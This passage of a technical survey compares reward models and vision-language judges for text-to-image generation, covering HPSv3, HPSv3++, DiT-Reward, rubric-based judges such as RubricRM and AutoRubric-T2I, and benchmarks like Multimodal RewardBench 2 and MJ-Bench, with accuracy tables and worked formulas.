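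HPSv3 also replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL-7B, a VLM from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, and changes the reward head to output a mean score and a standard deviation, which measures uncertainty, for each image. Training then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the range of scores that each image might deserve. If two mean scores differ by 2, the ordinary formula gives the higher one an 88% chance of winning. If each score also has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. A careless vote for the lower-scoring image then causes a loss of 1.3 instead of 2.1, so it has less influence on the scorer.

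The team's experiments roughly separate the effects of these changes. On HPSv3's own test pairs, CLIP trained on the new data was right 63.5% of the time, and Qwen2-VL-7B trained only on HPSv2's data was right 66.6%. Qwen2-VL-7B with the new data reached 76.9%. Neither the backbone nor the data helped much without the other, and the uncertainty estimate added only 0.6 points. Model size also mattered, since a 2-billion-parameter VLM from the same family reached only 66.3%. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of the new data, because the test pairs come from the same annotation project.

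### The LAION predictor, which never sees the prompt

LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes large image datasets, took a different approach with its aesthetic predictor. Its only input is CLIP's embedding of the image, v:

score = w · v + b

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that the score comes close to the ratings, from 1 to 10, that people gave to single images. Some of these ratings are for 250,000 photographs from dpchallenge.com. Others are for generated images from a collection that, according to Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, has more than 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings. The rest are for LAION's own set of logos. LAION also tried networks with several layers, which predicted the ratings slightly better, but it preferred how the linear version ranked images.

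The predictor gives the still life the same score whether the prompt was for two cups or a bicycle. This isn't a disadvantage for picking attractive pictures from a large collection, and Wu and colleagues note that the predictor helped clean the training data for Stable Diffusion.

Ratings of single images are influenced by preferences for particular subjects and styles. Comparisons partly avoid this because both images come from the same prompt. Ma and colleagues observed that product pictures tend to get lower aesthetic scores than other subjects, so they selected photographs separately within each category. They also found that LAION's predictor strongly favours oil paintings, and trained a replacement on 20,000 newly annotated images.

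### What a single vote mixes together

The LAION predictor also offers a rough way to check how much preference votes depend on looks alone, because it doesn't use the prompt. It agreed with people on 76.8% of HPSv2's test pairs, while plain CLIP, which only measures how well an image matches its prompt, agreed on 65.1%. On HPSv3's test pairs, the predictor agreed on 59.9% and CLIP on 48.6%, which is no better than chance. CLIP is a poor measure of instruction-following, so the comparison exaggerates how much more looks matter than matching the prompt. Still, the results fit the instructions given to annotators. HPSv2's guide put looks first, and HPSv3's annotators got the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation".

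Suppose an annotator follows HPSv2's guide and chooses the still life over the snapshot. The loss then raises the score of everything that distinguishes the still life, including the soft light, the glaze and the missing second cup. The effect of the missing cup would cancel out over many pairs if attractive images lacked objects no more often than plain ones. But annotators following the guide choose the better-looking image whenever looks seriously conflict with matching the prompt, so the scorer learns to penalize a missing object only slightly. More votes under the same guide don't help, because they reflect the same trade-off.

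Fast voting probably adds to the problem. The supplement to *HPSv3* reports average times per vote of about 6 and 10 seconds for two sample pairs. That is long enough to see which picture is prettier, but not to check a long prompt item by item.

### Old images and new generators

A reward model learns whatever cues separate winners from losers in its training data. About 21% of the images in ImageReward's data had malformed bodies, so a reward model could get many pairs right by detecting them, but that wouldn't help it choose between two images with sound anatomy. The reward model MPS agreed with people on 83.5% of HPSv2's test pairs but only 64.3% of HPSv3's, which include images from much newer generators. The annotators and instructions also changed, so the newer images may not explain the whole drop.

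*HPSv3++* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It measured how much HPSv3's scores varied among images generated from the same prompt. The standard deviation was 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a familiar kind of image, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image, a newer generator from Alibaba that was absent from HPSv3's training data. After further training on comparisons of Qwen-Image pictures, the standard deviation for Qwen-Image doubled to 5.63, while that for Stable Diffusion barely changed. This suggests that HPSv3's original scores for Qwen-Image had failed to reflect differences that people could see, rather than that the pictures were simply more alike.

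### HPSv3++: separate labels and a score that depends on the generator

HPSv3++ tried to fix both the mixed votes and the dated images. It collected 185,000 prompts and used Qwen-Image to make six images for each. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six for text-following, the paper's term for instruction-following, and then did the same for aesthetic quality. If they couldn't tell the images apart on one quality, HPSv3++ discarded the group for that quality. The best and worst images from each remaining group form a pair. In the aesthetic task, an image with a collapsed structure could not be picked as the best, however attractive its colours.

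All six images come from the same generator, as in best-of-N selection and RL, so a scorer can't judge these pairs correctly by recognising which generator made each image.

The team then checked the labels against two existing judges, HPSv3 and a VLM, and deleted a pair only if both disagreed with the human annotator. They also removed duplicates and bad prompts, which left 95,000 text-following pairs and 117,000 aesthetic pairs. The check probably removed many mistakes, but it also removed pairs where the annotator was right and both judges were wrong. The test pairs went through the same process, so accuracy on them is probably inflated.

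Training has two stages. The team first moved HPSv3 to a newer VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and trained it on the new pairs without letting it forget the old ones. At each step they computed the change that the new data called for, g_new, and the change that a batch of HPSv3's data called for, g_ref. If the two conflicted, meaning that their dot product was zero or negative, they removed the conflicting part:

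g = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

For example, if g_ref is (1, 0) and g_new is (−1, 2), the result is (0, 2). This update still improves the scorer on the new data but no longer directly worsens it on the old data.

In the second stage, the score becomes r(x, prompt | c, t), where c is the generator's capability and t is its training stage. A small network, the Capability Encoder, estimates c from the images themselves. The user supplies t, which is how far the generator has progressed through RL. Both quantities rescale and shift the signals inside the reward head. Much of the data for the second stage consists of images without human labels, taken from generators of different strength and from successive stages of RL. Part of the loss decreases as the scores within each group spread out.

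A scorer can give two images very different scores and still rank them in the wrong order, so a wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate ranking. In a preliminary test, widening the spread kept accuracy on HPSv3's test pairs at about 77.5% without improving it, while narrowing the spread cut accuracy to 75.5%.

The full model does much better than its predecessor:

| Version | HPSv3's test pairs | New aesthetic pairs | New text-following pairs |
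|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 74.5% | 73.3% |
| HPSv3 moved to Qwen3-VL | 77.6% | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| After the first stage | 76.5% | 74.7% | 79.8% |
| After both stages | 86.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Both stages, with a pretrained and frozen Capability Encoder | 77.8% | 75.1% | 80.9% |

The improvement in the second stage depends almost entirely on how the Capability Encoder is trained. It nearly vanished when the team trained the encoder to identify the source of an image and then froze it. The best version started from random weights and learned together with the reward head. Part of the 10-point gain on HPSv3's test pairs may come from the similarity between the test and the training, because those pairs mostly compare images from different generators and the second stage includes a ranking loss on such images. The rise in text-following accuracy is harder to explain, since all the human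 labels in this stage were about aesthetics.

HPSv3++ still returns a single score. Looks and prompt-following are labeled separately, but both kinds of pairs train the same reward head, and the formula doesn't include which quality a pair concerns. If an image is the best of six for looks and the worst for following the prompt, its looks pairs push its score up and its prompt-following pairs push it down. Separate labels let the team measure the two skills separately, but users can't change how the score weights them.

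To test the reward models' usefulness directly, the team trained Qwen-Image once with each one and showed 12 people the results for 100 prompts. The participants preferred the images from the version trained with HPSv3++ in 77.5% of comparisons.

### DiT-Reward: a generator as the backbone

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a network able to produce convincing images must contain information about what makes them convincing. Its backbone is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose main component is a diffusion transformer (DiT) with about 8 billion parameters and 38 layers.

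To score an image, an encoder first compresses it into a grid of numbers called a latent, z₀. The transformer learned its job on noisy latents, and a perfectly clean one would be unlike its training data. The method therefore mixes in a little random noise, ε:

z = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ ε, with τ = 0.005

The method limits the noise it adds to the image's latent, because much more would damage the picture being judged. The transformer processes the noisy latent together with the prompt. The method reads the transformer's internal signals for the image at four layers, rather than letting it remove the noise. It averages each layer's signals over all positions in the picture and joins the results into a list of 9,728 numbers. A small reward head turns this list into a score, and training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

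DiT-Reward was trained on the same mix of data as HPSv3, so comparing the two mainly tests their backbones. DiT-Reward was right on 77.6% of HPSv3's test pairs, against 76.9% for HPSv3, and on 85.6% of HPSv2's, against 85.4%. It also led by 67.0% to 66.8% on ImageReward's test pairs, but chance could easily produce a 0.2-point gap in a test of 6,399 pairs. On Pick-a-Pic, DiT-Reward scored 66.7%. It is unclear whether that beats HPSv3, because Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3, while Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they tested the published model under the official rules. Overall, the two backbones predict preferences about equally well, even though DiT-Reward's was built to make images.

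The generator already contained much of the relevant information before any preference training. When Yang and colleagues froze it and trained only the reward head, accuracy on HPSv3's test pairs was 72.3%. On ImageReward's pairs, however, the frozen version reached only 57.5%, almost 10 points below the fully trained one. The information is also spread unevenly across the layers. Accuracy was 58.7% for a scorer that used only the earliest layer and 72.0% for one that used layer 24, and it declined in later layers. A larger model helped, as it had for HPSv3. A fully trained version based on the 2.5-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium got 71.5%, slightly less than the frozen version of the larger model.

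When DiT-Reward is used to train a generator that has the same kind of latent, it can score the latent directly, without decoding it into an image and encoding it again. This takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. With other generators, DiT-Reward has to score the finished image, which takes 154 milliseconds and makes it slower than HPSv3.

The choice of backbone also affected what a generator learned from the scores. Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with each reward model and had two VLMs, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash, grade the images from 1 to 10. GPT-5 gave the DiT-Reward version an overall average of 7.41 and the HPSv3 version 7.18, while Gemini gave them 7.02 and 6.61. The DiT-Reward version was better on visual quality, realism and detail, but about 0.1 points worse at matching the prompt. The team suspects that a generator is a better source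 of information about image structure, and a VLM about following text. DiT-Reward's head uses only the transformer's image signals, and they suggest that adding its text signals might improve instruction-following.

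## Does it help if the judge writes its own criteria and reasons?

Reward models such as HPSv3 return a score without a reason. VLMs can write, so researchers have tried making the judge give its reasons before its verdict.

An early example is VIEScore, which Ku, Jiang and colleagues presented in 2024. It prompts a general VLM, with no extra training, to write a rationale and give separate scores from 0 to 10, some for how well the image matches the instructions and others for perceptual quality. The overall score is the square root of the product of the lowest score in each group. An image whose lowest scores are 1 for matching the instructions and 9 for quality therefore gets 3, whereas the average of the two would be 5.

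Later judges learned from preference data how to reason, as the UnifiedReward family illustrates. The first version gives its judgment directly. UnifiedReward-Think reasons in writing first but uses fixed criteria, and UnifiedReward-Flex adapts its criteria to each case. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on the 1,000 text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 50%. The first version agreed with people on 57.9% of pairs, UnifiedReward-Think on 65.5% and UnifiedReward-Flex on 69.2%.

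The direct and reasoning versions both use the Qwen3.5-9B backbone, so model size can't explain the gap between them. But the same backbone without preference training reached 66.3% when prompted to reason step by step, so UnifiedReward-Think's training brought no improvement over that prompt on these pairs. The training did help on GenAI-Bench, where UnifiedReward-Think scored 72.8% and the backbone without that training scored 63.3%.

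Accuracies in the rest of this section are for the same 1,000 pairs unless the text names another test.

### Working backwards from a known choice

Paying people to write the reasons for their choices is expensive. In *RationalRewards*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a VLM reconstruct the reasons instead, using 50,000 text-to-image pairs and 30,000 image-editing pairs from existing datasets.

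First, a teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the prompt, both images and a hint stating which image people preferred. For text-to-image pairs, it compares how well the images match the prompt, their physical and visual quality, and any lettering. It justifies each comparison and gives each image a decimal score from 1 to 4.

In the second step, the teacher rereads each of its rationales without the hint and has to name the preferred image. If its answer doesn't match the human choice, the team discards the rationale. About 72% of the rationales pass this filter.

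Finally, a smaller student model, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the surviving rationales without the hint. It also has to score single images, because RL needs a score for each one. To teach it this, the teacher assesses each image separately, using the rationale from the comparison as a reference, and the student learns from these assessments.

A formula from statistics motivates the three steps. Let d be the prompt and the two images, y the human choice and z a rationale. Then

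log P(y | d) ≥ average of log P(y | d, z) − KL(q(z | d, y) ‖ P(z | d))

Here q describes the rationales the teacher writes when it is shown the real choice, and P describes the student. The left side measures the probability the student gives to that choice, and the right side is a lower bound on it. The filter raises the first term by keeping rationales that make the choice predictable. Training the student shrinks the second term, which is the gap between the rationales the teacher writes with the choice and those the student writes without it.

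The 8B model agreed with people on 59.4% of pairs before training and 64.2% after, about the same as its teacher (64.1%), which is four times as large. Wang and colleagues also tried plain distillation, in which the student copies the teacher's judgments without anchoring them to human choices. That lowered agreement to 57.4%. The comparison shows that a teacher's unguided judgments are poor training data. It doesn't show that reasons are worth more than bare labels, because plain distillation left out both the human choices and the anchored reasons.

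The model is competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro on GenAI-Bench, as the abstract claims, scoring 69.8% to Gemini's 66.2%. But on Multimodal RewardBench 2, it scored 64.2% to Gemini's 70.5%.

### Using the critique to improve images

Training a generator with RationalRewards uses only the judge's scores, not its written critique. Those scores still raised the generator FLUX.1-dev from 61.0 to 70.3 on UniGenBench++, a test of instruction-following. FLUX.1-dev reached 66.5 with the untrained 32B VLM as judge and fell to 60.1 with MultiReward, which returns a single number. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved by about 10 points overall, but its score for lettering dropped from 15.2 to 10.1.

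A second use of RationalRewards relies on the critique itself and leaves the generator unchanged. After the generator makes an image, RationalRewards writes a critique and a revised prompt. If any score is below 3, the generator tries again with the revised prompt. This adds about 0.4 seconds of judging per image, plus the time to make the second image. By comparison, RL took about 384 GPU-hours per generator.

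Wang and colleagues tested this loop on image editing. On PICA-Bench, which checks whether edits respect physics, the Qwen-Image-Edit model scored 49.7 by itself, 54.1 after RL and 55.7 with revised prompts. A tool that rewrites prompts without looking at the image reached only 51.0, so the critiques probably pick up real faults. On ImgEdit-Bench, a more general test, prompt revision scored 4.43 and RL 4.38, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the 4.43 came from the original generator or the one already trained with RL.

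### Criteria written for one comparison

RationalRewards uses the same headings for every prompt. Kan and colleagues object that a realistic scene needs plausible physics, while a fantasy scene may need novelty. Their judge, RubricRM, reads the prompt and both images, then writes a new rubric, usually with about four criteria. It gives each criterion i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and describes what earns each grade from 0 to 4. It then gives each image a grade s_i on every criterion and picks the image with the higher total, Σ w_i s_i.

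One of the team's examples uses the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot". Gemini 3.1 Pro, the teacher, produced the reference grades, and RubricRM produced the others during training.

| Criterion | Weight | Reference, image A | Reference, image B | RubricRM, image A | RubricRM, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera perspective | 0.40 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Thematic depiction | 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
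| Structural integrity | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 3.1 |

In the reference, image A shows the theme better, but image B wins because it has the overhead view. If the weight on camera perspective were below 0.22 and the weight taken from it went to the theme, image A would win with the same grades.

RubricRM also chose image B, but it got the theme the wrong way round. A reward for the right verdict alone would have missed this mistake, so the team rewards each criterion separately:

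reward = φ × (1 − |model's gap − reference gap| / 8)

A gap is image A's grade minus image B's. The factor φ is 1 if both gaps have the same sign or both are zero, 0.6 if only one is zero, and 0.1 if they have opposite signs. For the theme, the gaps are −1 and 2, so the reward is 0.1 × 0.625, or about 0.06. The weighted reward for the whole answer is 0.63 out of 1.

Before this RL stage, RubricRM is trained to imitate complete rubrics and grades that Gemini generated given the human choice, much as in RationalRewards. The team discarded any rubric whose totals contradicted that choice.

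Kan and colleagues also ran the comparison that RationalRewards lacks, training the same backbones on the same pairs with only the human choices as targets:

| Backbone | No training | Choices only | Rubrics | Rubrics, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.3% | 65.1% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.9% | 66.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |

Rubrics beat bare choices by 5.0 and 3.9 points. Part of that advantage may come from Gemini, which scored 74.4% in the team's own test, since only the rubrics included its analysis of each pair.

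### One list of rules for every prompt

A judge can also work from a fixed list of criteria learned from human choices. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) learns its list from only 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns the explanations into general rules. Qwen3-VL-8B checks every image against every rule, and its probability of answering "Yes" to rule j is the score s_j. The image's total score is r = Σ w_j s_j, where w_j is the weight of rule j.

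Logistic regression finds the weights by minimising

λ Σ |w_j| − Σ log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

where the second sum runs over the preference pairs. That sum is the Bradley–Terry loss used for ordinary reward models. The first sum is an ℓ1 penalty, which charges for every bit of weight and so pushes the weights of weak or redundant rules to exactly zero. The method keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights. It then looks for pairs that these rules rank wrongly, has Gemini work out what is missing, adds new rules and fits the weights again, for ten rounds.

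The resulting judge reached 62.5% accuracy, compared with 59.4% for the same VLM when it compared the two images without rules. When the VLM scored images one at a time without rules, it reached 58.0% with ties counted as half right. The paper reports 26.5% for this setup because it counts every tie as an error. The regression contributed little. Adding the ℓ1 step to an existing set of rules raised accuracy by 0.1 points, and allowing only positive weights added 0.9. Most of the remaining gain came from studying wrongly ranked pairs and choosing a more varied starting set.

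The learned weights show how much each rule counts toward the score. In a list fitted to HPSv3's preference pairs, the top rule asks for sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere and has a weight of 1.52. A rule that the image must include every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Suppose the VLM gives the still life with the missing cup 0.9 for lighting and 0.3 for objects, and gives the plain snapshot 0.4 and 0.95. On these two rules, the still life wins by 1.52 to 1.08. HPSv3 may make a similar trade-off, but its single score doesn't show it. The individual weights can mislead, though, because several rules on the list concern missing objects and the weight is divided among them.

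*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026) applied a learned rubric to a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reports that its method, ARR, raised pairwise accuracy from 75.1% to 78.9%. A VLM writes five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, and a separate check tests whether each one leads to the human choice. The VLM revises those that fail, up to five times. A language model then merges those that pass into a single rubric. The judge uses this rubric for every prompt in a task, although the abstract describes the rubrics as prompt-specific. It sets no numerical weights and reaches one overall verdict with the rubric in view.

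Rubrics from a weaker model helped too. In a separate test on HPSv3's pairs, Gemini scored 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with one written by Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2% with one it wrote itself.

### Reports from specialist models

Good criteria are of little use if the VLM judge can't see the fault. In *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, Do, Yoon and colleagues therefore gave the judge reports from other models. For generated images, the reports list the objects a detector found, describe the aesthetics, estimate how much of the picture contains visual flaws and rate its technical quality. The judge reads them before it writes its analysis and verdict.

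The reports helped GPT-4o most when it scored single images. On one set of 4,000 images, the correlation between its scores and people's scores rose from 0.72 to 0.80. On ImageReward's pairs, its accuracy rose only from 57.7% to 58.0%. Without the reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged pairs more accurately than GPT-4o, but the full set of reports lowered its accuracy from 61.8% to 60.8% on ImageReward's pairs and from 78.2% to 74.6% on pairs of edited photographs. Letting Gemini pick which reports to read didn't restore its original accuracy on either set.

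One likely reason is that some specialist models are less reliable than the VLM that receives their reports. The technical-quality model, when used alone as a judge, was right on only 22% of the edited pairs. Do and colleagues got larger gains, of up to 13%, by training a VLM on rationales written with access to the reports and the human choice.

### What the gains cost

Most of the improvements above are between three and seven points, and some of the gain may come from better prompting. Qwen3-VL-8B, with no extra training and no rubric, scored 57.6% in the ARR paper, 59.4% in RationalRewards and 61.2% in Kan and colleagues' test, where the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. ARR raised its score to 62.7%, 5.1 points above the lowest of these baselines but only 1.5 above the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro's baseline varied less, from 74.4% to 75.1%, so its gain from ARR is more convincing.

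Rules also help less when the judge is already strong. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, AutoRubric-T2I reached 70.8% or 71.4%, depending on where its training pairs came from. Gemini reached 70.8% by comparing the images directly.

The clearest benefit is that these methods need fewer human labels. AutoRubric-T2I needed 256 pairs and ARR as few as 100, whereas HPSv3 was trained on about 1.5 million. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge that writes a critique before its score on 3% of the data used for a plain scorer. These methods can use so few labels because large VLMs have already learned a good deal about images, and the labels mainly show which parts of that knowledge people care about.

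The computation needed to score images varies much more. ARR writes its rubric once, so each later verdict takes one call with a longer prompt. AutoRubric-T2I makes 20 calls per image, which Kao and colleagues estimate takes about 20 times as much computation as a VLM-based reward model. That is manageable for ranking a few generators but a heavy load in RL training, where a run with 40,000 images would need 800,000 calls. *APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler training reward, an unweighted checklist of up to ten items per prompt.

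### Does the reason decide the verdict?

RubricRM adds up weighted grades to reach its verdict, but it's unclear what determines the grades and weights. The model sees both images when it writes its rubric, so it could pick a winner from an overall impression and then choose criteria that favour it. Its training may even encourage this, because Gemini was given the winner before it wrote each training example.

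The weights also vary from one attempt to the next. When Kan and colleagues generated five rubrics for the same prompt and images, the weights of matching criteria differed by about 0.10 on average. A typical weight in a four-part rubric is about 0.25, so a difference of that size can reverse a close verdict. The team warns users not to treat the rubrics as "guaranteed causal explanations of a decision". AutoRubric-T2I has less of this problem because its rules and weights are fixed before it receives the images, and it checks each rule in a separate call.

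The filter in RationalRewards checks whether a rationale points to the right winner. It can't check whether the rationale is true of the images, because its published prompt contains only the user's request and the rationale. A rationale that falsely describes the losing image as having garbled lettering would pass, since it still points to the right winner.

ARR provides a more direct test by swapping the two images, which would not change a verdict based only on the rubric. On HPSv3's pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rubric was right 92.2% of the time in the original order and 64.4% in the reverse order, so the verdict depended on the order of the images for at least 27.8% of the pairs. Without the rubric, the gap was only slightly larger, at 30 points. Adding examples of human choices with reasons to the instructions for writing rubrics cut the gap to 9 points and raised average accuracy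 to 90.8%. HPSv3++ reached only 86.7% after training on far more data, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

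## How often do judges agree with people?

The best published judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the learned rubric from *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, agrees with people on about 79% of the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the accuracies in the previous section come from the same benchmark.

Hu and colleagues released the test with scores for the judges available at the time, and other teams have since added scores for newer judges. The table includes the Thinking Reward Model from *Think Before You Score* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter VLM that writes criteria for each case before scoring it.

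| Judge | Type | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a learned rubric | VLM | 78.9% | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | VLM | 74.4% | Kan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | VLM | 74.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | VLM | 72.7% | Kan and colleagues |
| RubricRM, 9B | VLM trained to write rubrics | 72.0% | Kan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VLM | 70.8% | Kan and colleagues |
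| GPT-5 | VLM | 70.5% | Hu and colleagues |
| Thinking Reward Model | VLM trained to write rubrics | 67.9% | *Think Before You Score* |
| GPT-5.4 | VLM | 67.5% | Kan and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VLM | 64.1% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | VLM | 60.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Reward model | 60.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | Reward model | 59.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| PickScore | Reward model | 58.6% | Hu and colleagues |
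| VQAScore | VLM's probability of "Yes" | 58.3% | Hu and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | Reward model | 54.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageReward | Reward model | 54.0% | Hu and colleagues |
| CLIPScore | Embedding similarity | 51.0% | Hu and colleagues |

With 1,000 pairs, chance alone can move a score by nearly 3 points in either direction, so GPT-4o, HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are effectively tied. GPT-5.4 may have scored lower than the older GPT-5 partly because of chance or a difference in prompts.

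Training on human choices helps models agree with people. PickScore and CLIPScore both use CLIP, but PickScore, which was trained on human choices, scored 7.6 points higher. UnifiedReward scored 9.4 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the VLM it started from. However, large VLMs without this training scored even higher. Hu and colleagues suspect that one reason is that the reward models were trained on older images.

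### How the test works

The prompts come from five existing benchmarks, and the images come from generators of 2025 and earlier, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1. Nine VLMs first judged each pair of images in both orders, giving 18 verdicts. Hu and colleagues discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of its verdicts (17 of 18) were the same. Three annotators then rated each remaining pair, and the team kept those with a clear preference, about half.

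Each judge being tested sees every pair twice, with the images swapped the second time, and both verdicts count. A judge that picks a different image after the swap gets half credit for that pair, so a judge that always picks the first image scores exactly 50%.

### What a score of 74% means

Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% is its accuracy on pairs that are hard for VLMs but clear to people. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs could be quite different. If half of all ordinary pairs were easy, and a judge got 97% of those right and 74% of the others, its overall accuracy would be about 86%. Adding back the ambiguous pairs would lower that figure, because no judge can reliably predict a preference that people barely have.

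The first filter may also favour some judges. Eight of the nine VLMs used for filtering came from OpenAI or Google, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The filter removed easy pairs that these two had helped to identify, some of which a judge from another company might have got wrong. That probably puts the filtering judges at a slight disadvantage. The effect on newer models from the same companies, such as Gemini 3 Pro, is harder to predict because they may judge some pairs in similar ways.

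The filter also hides mistakes that VLMs share. If nearly all nine VLMs chose the image that people would have rejected, the filter removed the pair before anyone could discover the mistake. Hu and colleagues argue that the 90% threshold and the variety of judges keep this bias small.

### The human ceiling

Human annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time on the text-to-image pairs, but Hu and colleagues measured this after removing the pairs on which people disagreed, which produced much of the agreement. The figure may therefore exaggerate how far judges fall short of people. ImageReward's annotators agreed on only about 65% of their pairs.

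The highest score a judge can reach depends on how divided people are. Suppose 60% of all viewers prefer image A. The majority among three randomly chosen annotators then favours A with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65

A perfect judge, which always picks the image that most people prefer, would be marked wrong on 35% of such pairs. If 90% of viewers prefer A, the same calculation shows that a perfect judge would be marked right on 97% of pairs. A ceiling of about 95% is plausible for the clear pairs in this test, but far too high for a random sample of close pairs.

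A VLM can also outscore individual people on questions that have a reference answer. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tested people and VLMs on questions about generated images, including their geometric structure and whether their content fits knowledge of the world. People scored between 68% and 73%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% and Gemini 3 Pro 84%. A VLM can evidently outperform individuals on such questions and still be worse than people at predicting which picture people like.

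### One generator or two

About 57% of the pairs show two images from the same generator. All five of the best judges in the original test found these harder:

| Judge | Same generator | Different generators | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4% | 79.7% | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 73.4% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 75.6% | 8.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.6% | 71.4% | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1% | 71.0% | 11.9 |

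Two generators often differ in general ability, so the difference between their images is large and easy for the judge to see. Two images from one generator tend to share a style and level of finish, so the better one may differ only in a detail. The first column is the relevant one for best-of-N selection and RL, and in it Qwen3-VL-32B is only 9 points above chance.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of prompt. Kao and colleagues split the results by the benchmark that supplied the prompt. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 78.5% of the pairs from RealUnify but only 65.0% of those from WISE, whose prompts require knowledge of the world. Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 62.4% of the RealUnify pairs and 50.9% of the WISE pairs. These two groups have only about 100 pairs each, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but all three VLMs tested did worst on WISE.

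### Repeated votes and best-of-N selection

Hu and colleagues tried to improve judges by asking for up to nine verdicts per pair and taking the majority. GPT and Gemini models gained about 1 point, and Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. The test used 300 examples from each of the benchmark's four tasks, which also include image editing and visual reasoning.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most, rising from 71.3% to 72.5%. If its errors had been independent across attempts and equally likely on every pair, a majority vote over nine attempts would have been right about 92% of the time. Instead, the judge mostly repeated the same mistakes, which more votes can't correct.

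Hu and colleagues also tested whether judges that are more accurate on their pairs pick better images. For each prompt, a generator made eight images, and each of seven judges picked one through a knockout tournament. The researchers then scored the chosen images with an existing benchmark. With GPT-5 as the judge, the generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79%. The correlation between a judge's accuracy and the score of its chosen images was above 0.8 for both generators in each of the four tasks.

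The correlation supports using the pairs as a test, though seven judges are a small sample. Even if the true correlation were as low as 0.1, a sample of seven could show a correlation of 0.8 by chance. That is less likely because the result repeats across tasks, but each task uses the same judges.

A second reason for caution is that the improvement was measured with each benchmark's own metric, not with new human votes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared VLM graders with people and found the VLMs too lenient towards images that another VLM had picked. Two graders from different model families were both too lenient in this way. When a VLM grades a VLM's selections, part of the measured gain may therefore come from errors that the two share.

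### MJ-Bench: four separate tests

A single accuracy for overall preference doesn't show what a judge is good at. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested judges separately on alignment (its term for instruction-following), safety, image quality and bias. In the first three tests, each pair of images has one that is better for a reason people can verify. The last column gives the results for CLIP, leaving out ties in the first three tests.

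| Test | How the team made the pairs | Correct response | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A VLM selected pairs from three public datasets, and people checked them | Prefer the image with the right objects, attributes, actions, positions and count | 59.5% |
| Safety | The team removed the most toxic words from a harmful prompt and generated both versions, or painted over explicit content in an image | Prefer the harmless image | 33.3% |
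| Quality | Software distorted a hand, face or other body part, or blurred the picture | Prefer the intact image | 68.4% |
| Bias | The team varied the age, race, gender and other traits of a person shown in a given job or field of study | Give every version about the same score | 57.4% |

CLIP scored well below chance on safety, which means it usually preferred the harmful image, probably because a violent picture better matches a violent prompt. A judge can therefore be right about instruction-following and wrong about safety on the same pair.

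In the bias test, the judge rates how likely the person in each image is to have a certain occupation, and a pair counts as correct if the two ratings differ by less than a set threshold. A judge that gave every image a 5 would get a perfect score. It would fail the other three tests, so the bias result is informative only alongside them.

In the 2024 results, GPT-4o was the best judge on average. Small scoring models, such as those based on CLIP, beat open VLMs on alignment and quality, while VLMs were better on safety and bias. VLMs also gave more accurate feedback when they graded in words rather than numbers. To see whether the scores mattered in practice, the team trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from different judges and had people rank the results. The rankings broadly matched the test scores.

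A later version of *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) added tests of composition and visualization, and GPT-4o again came first on average. That ranking is now out of date. GPT-4o scored 60.3% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and Hu and colleagues concluded from this that it is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest generators.

### Wrong labels in GenAI-Bench

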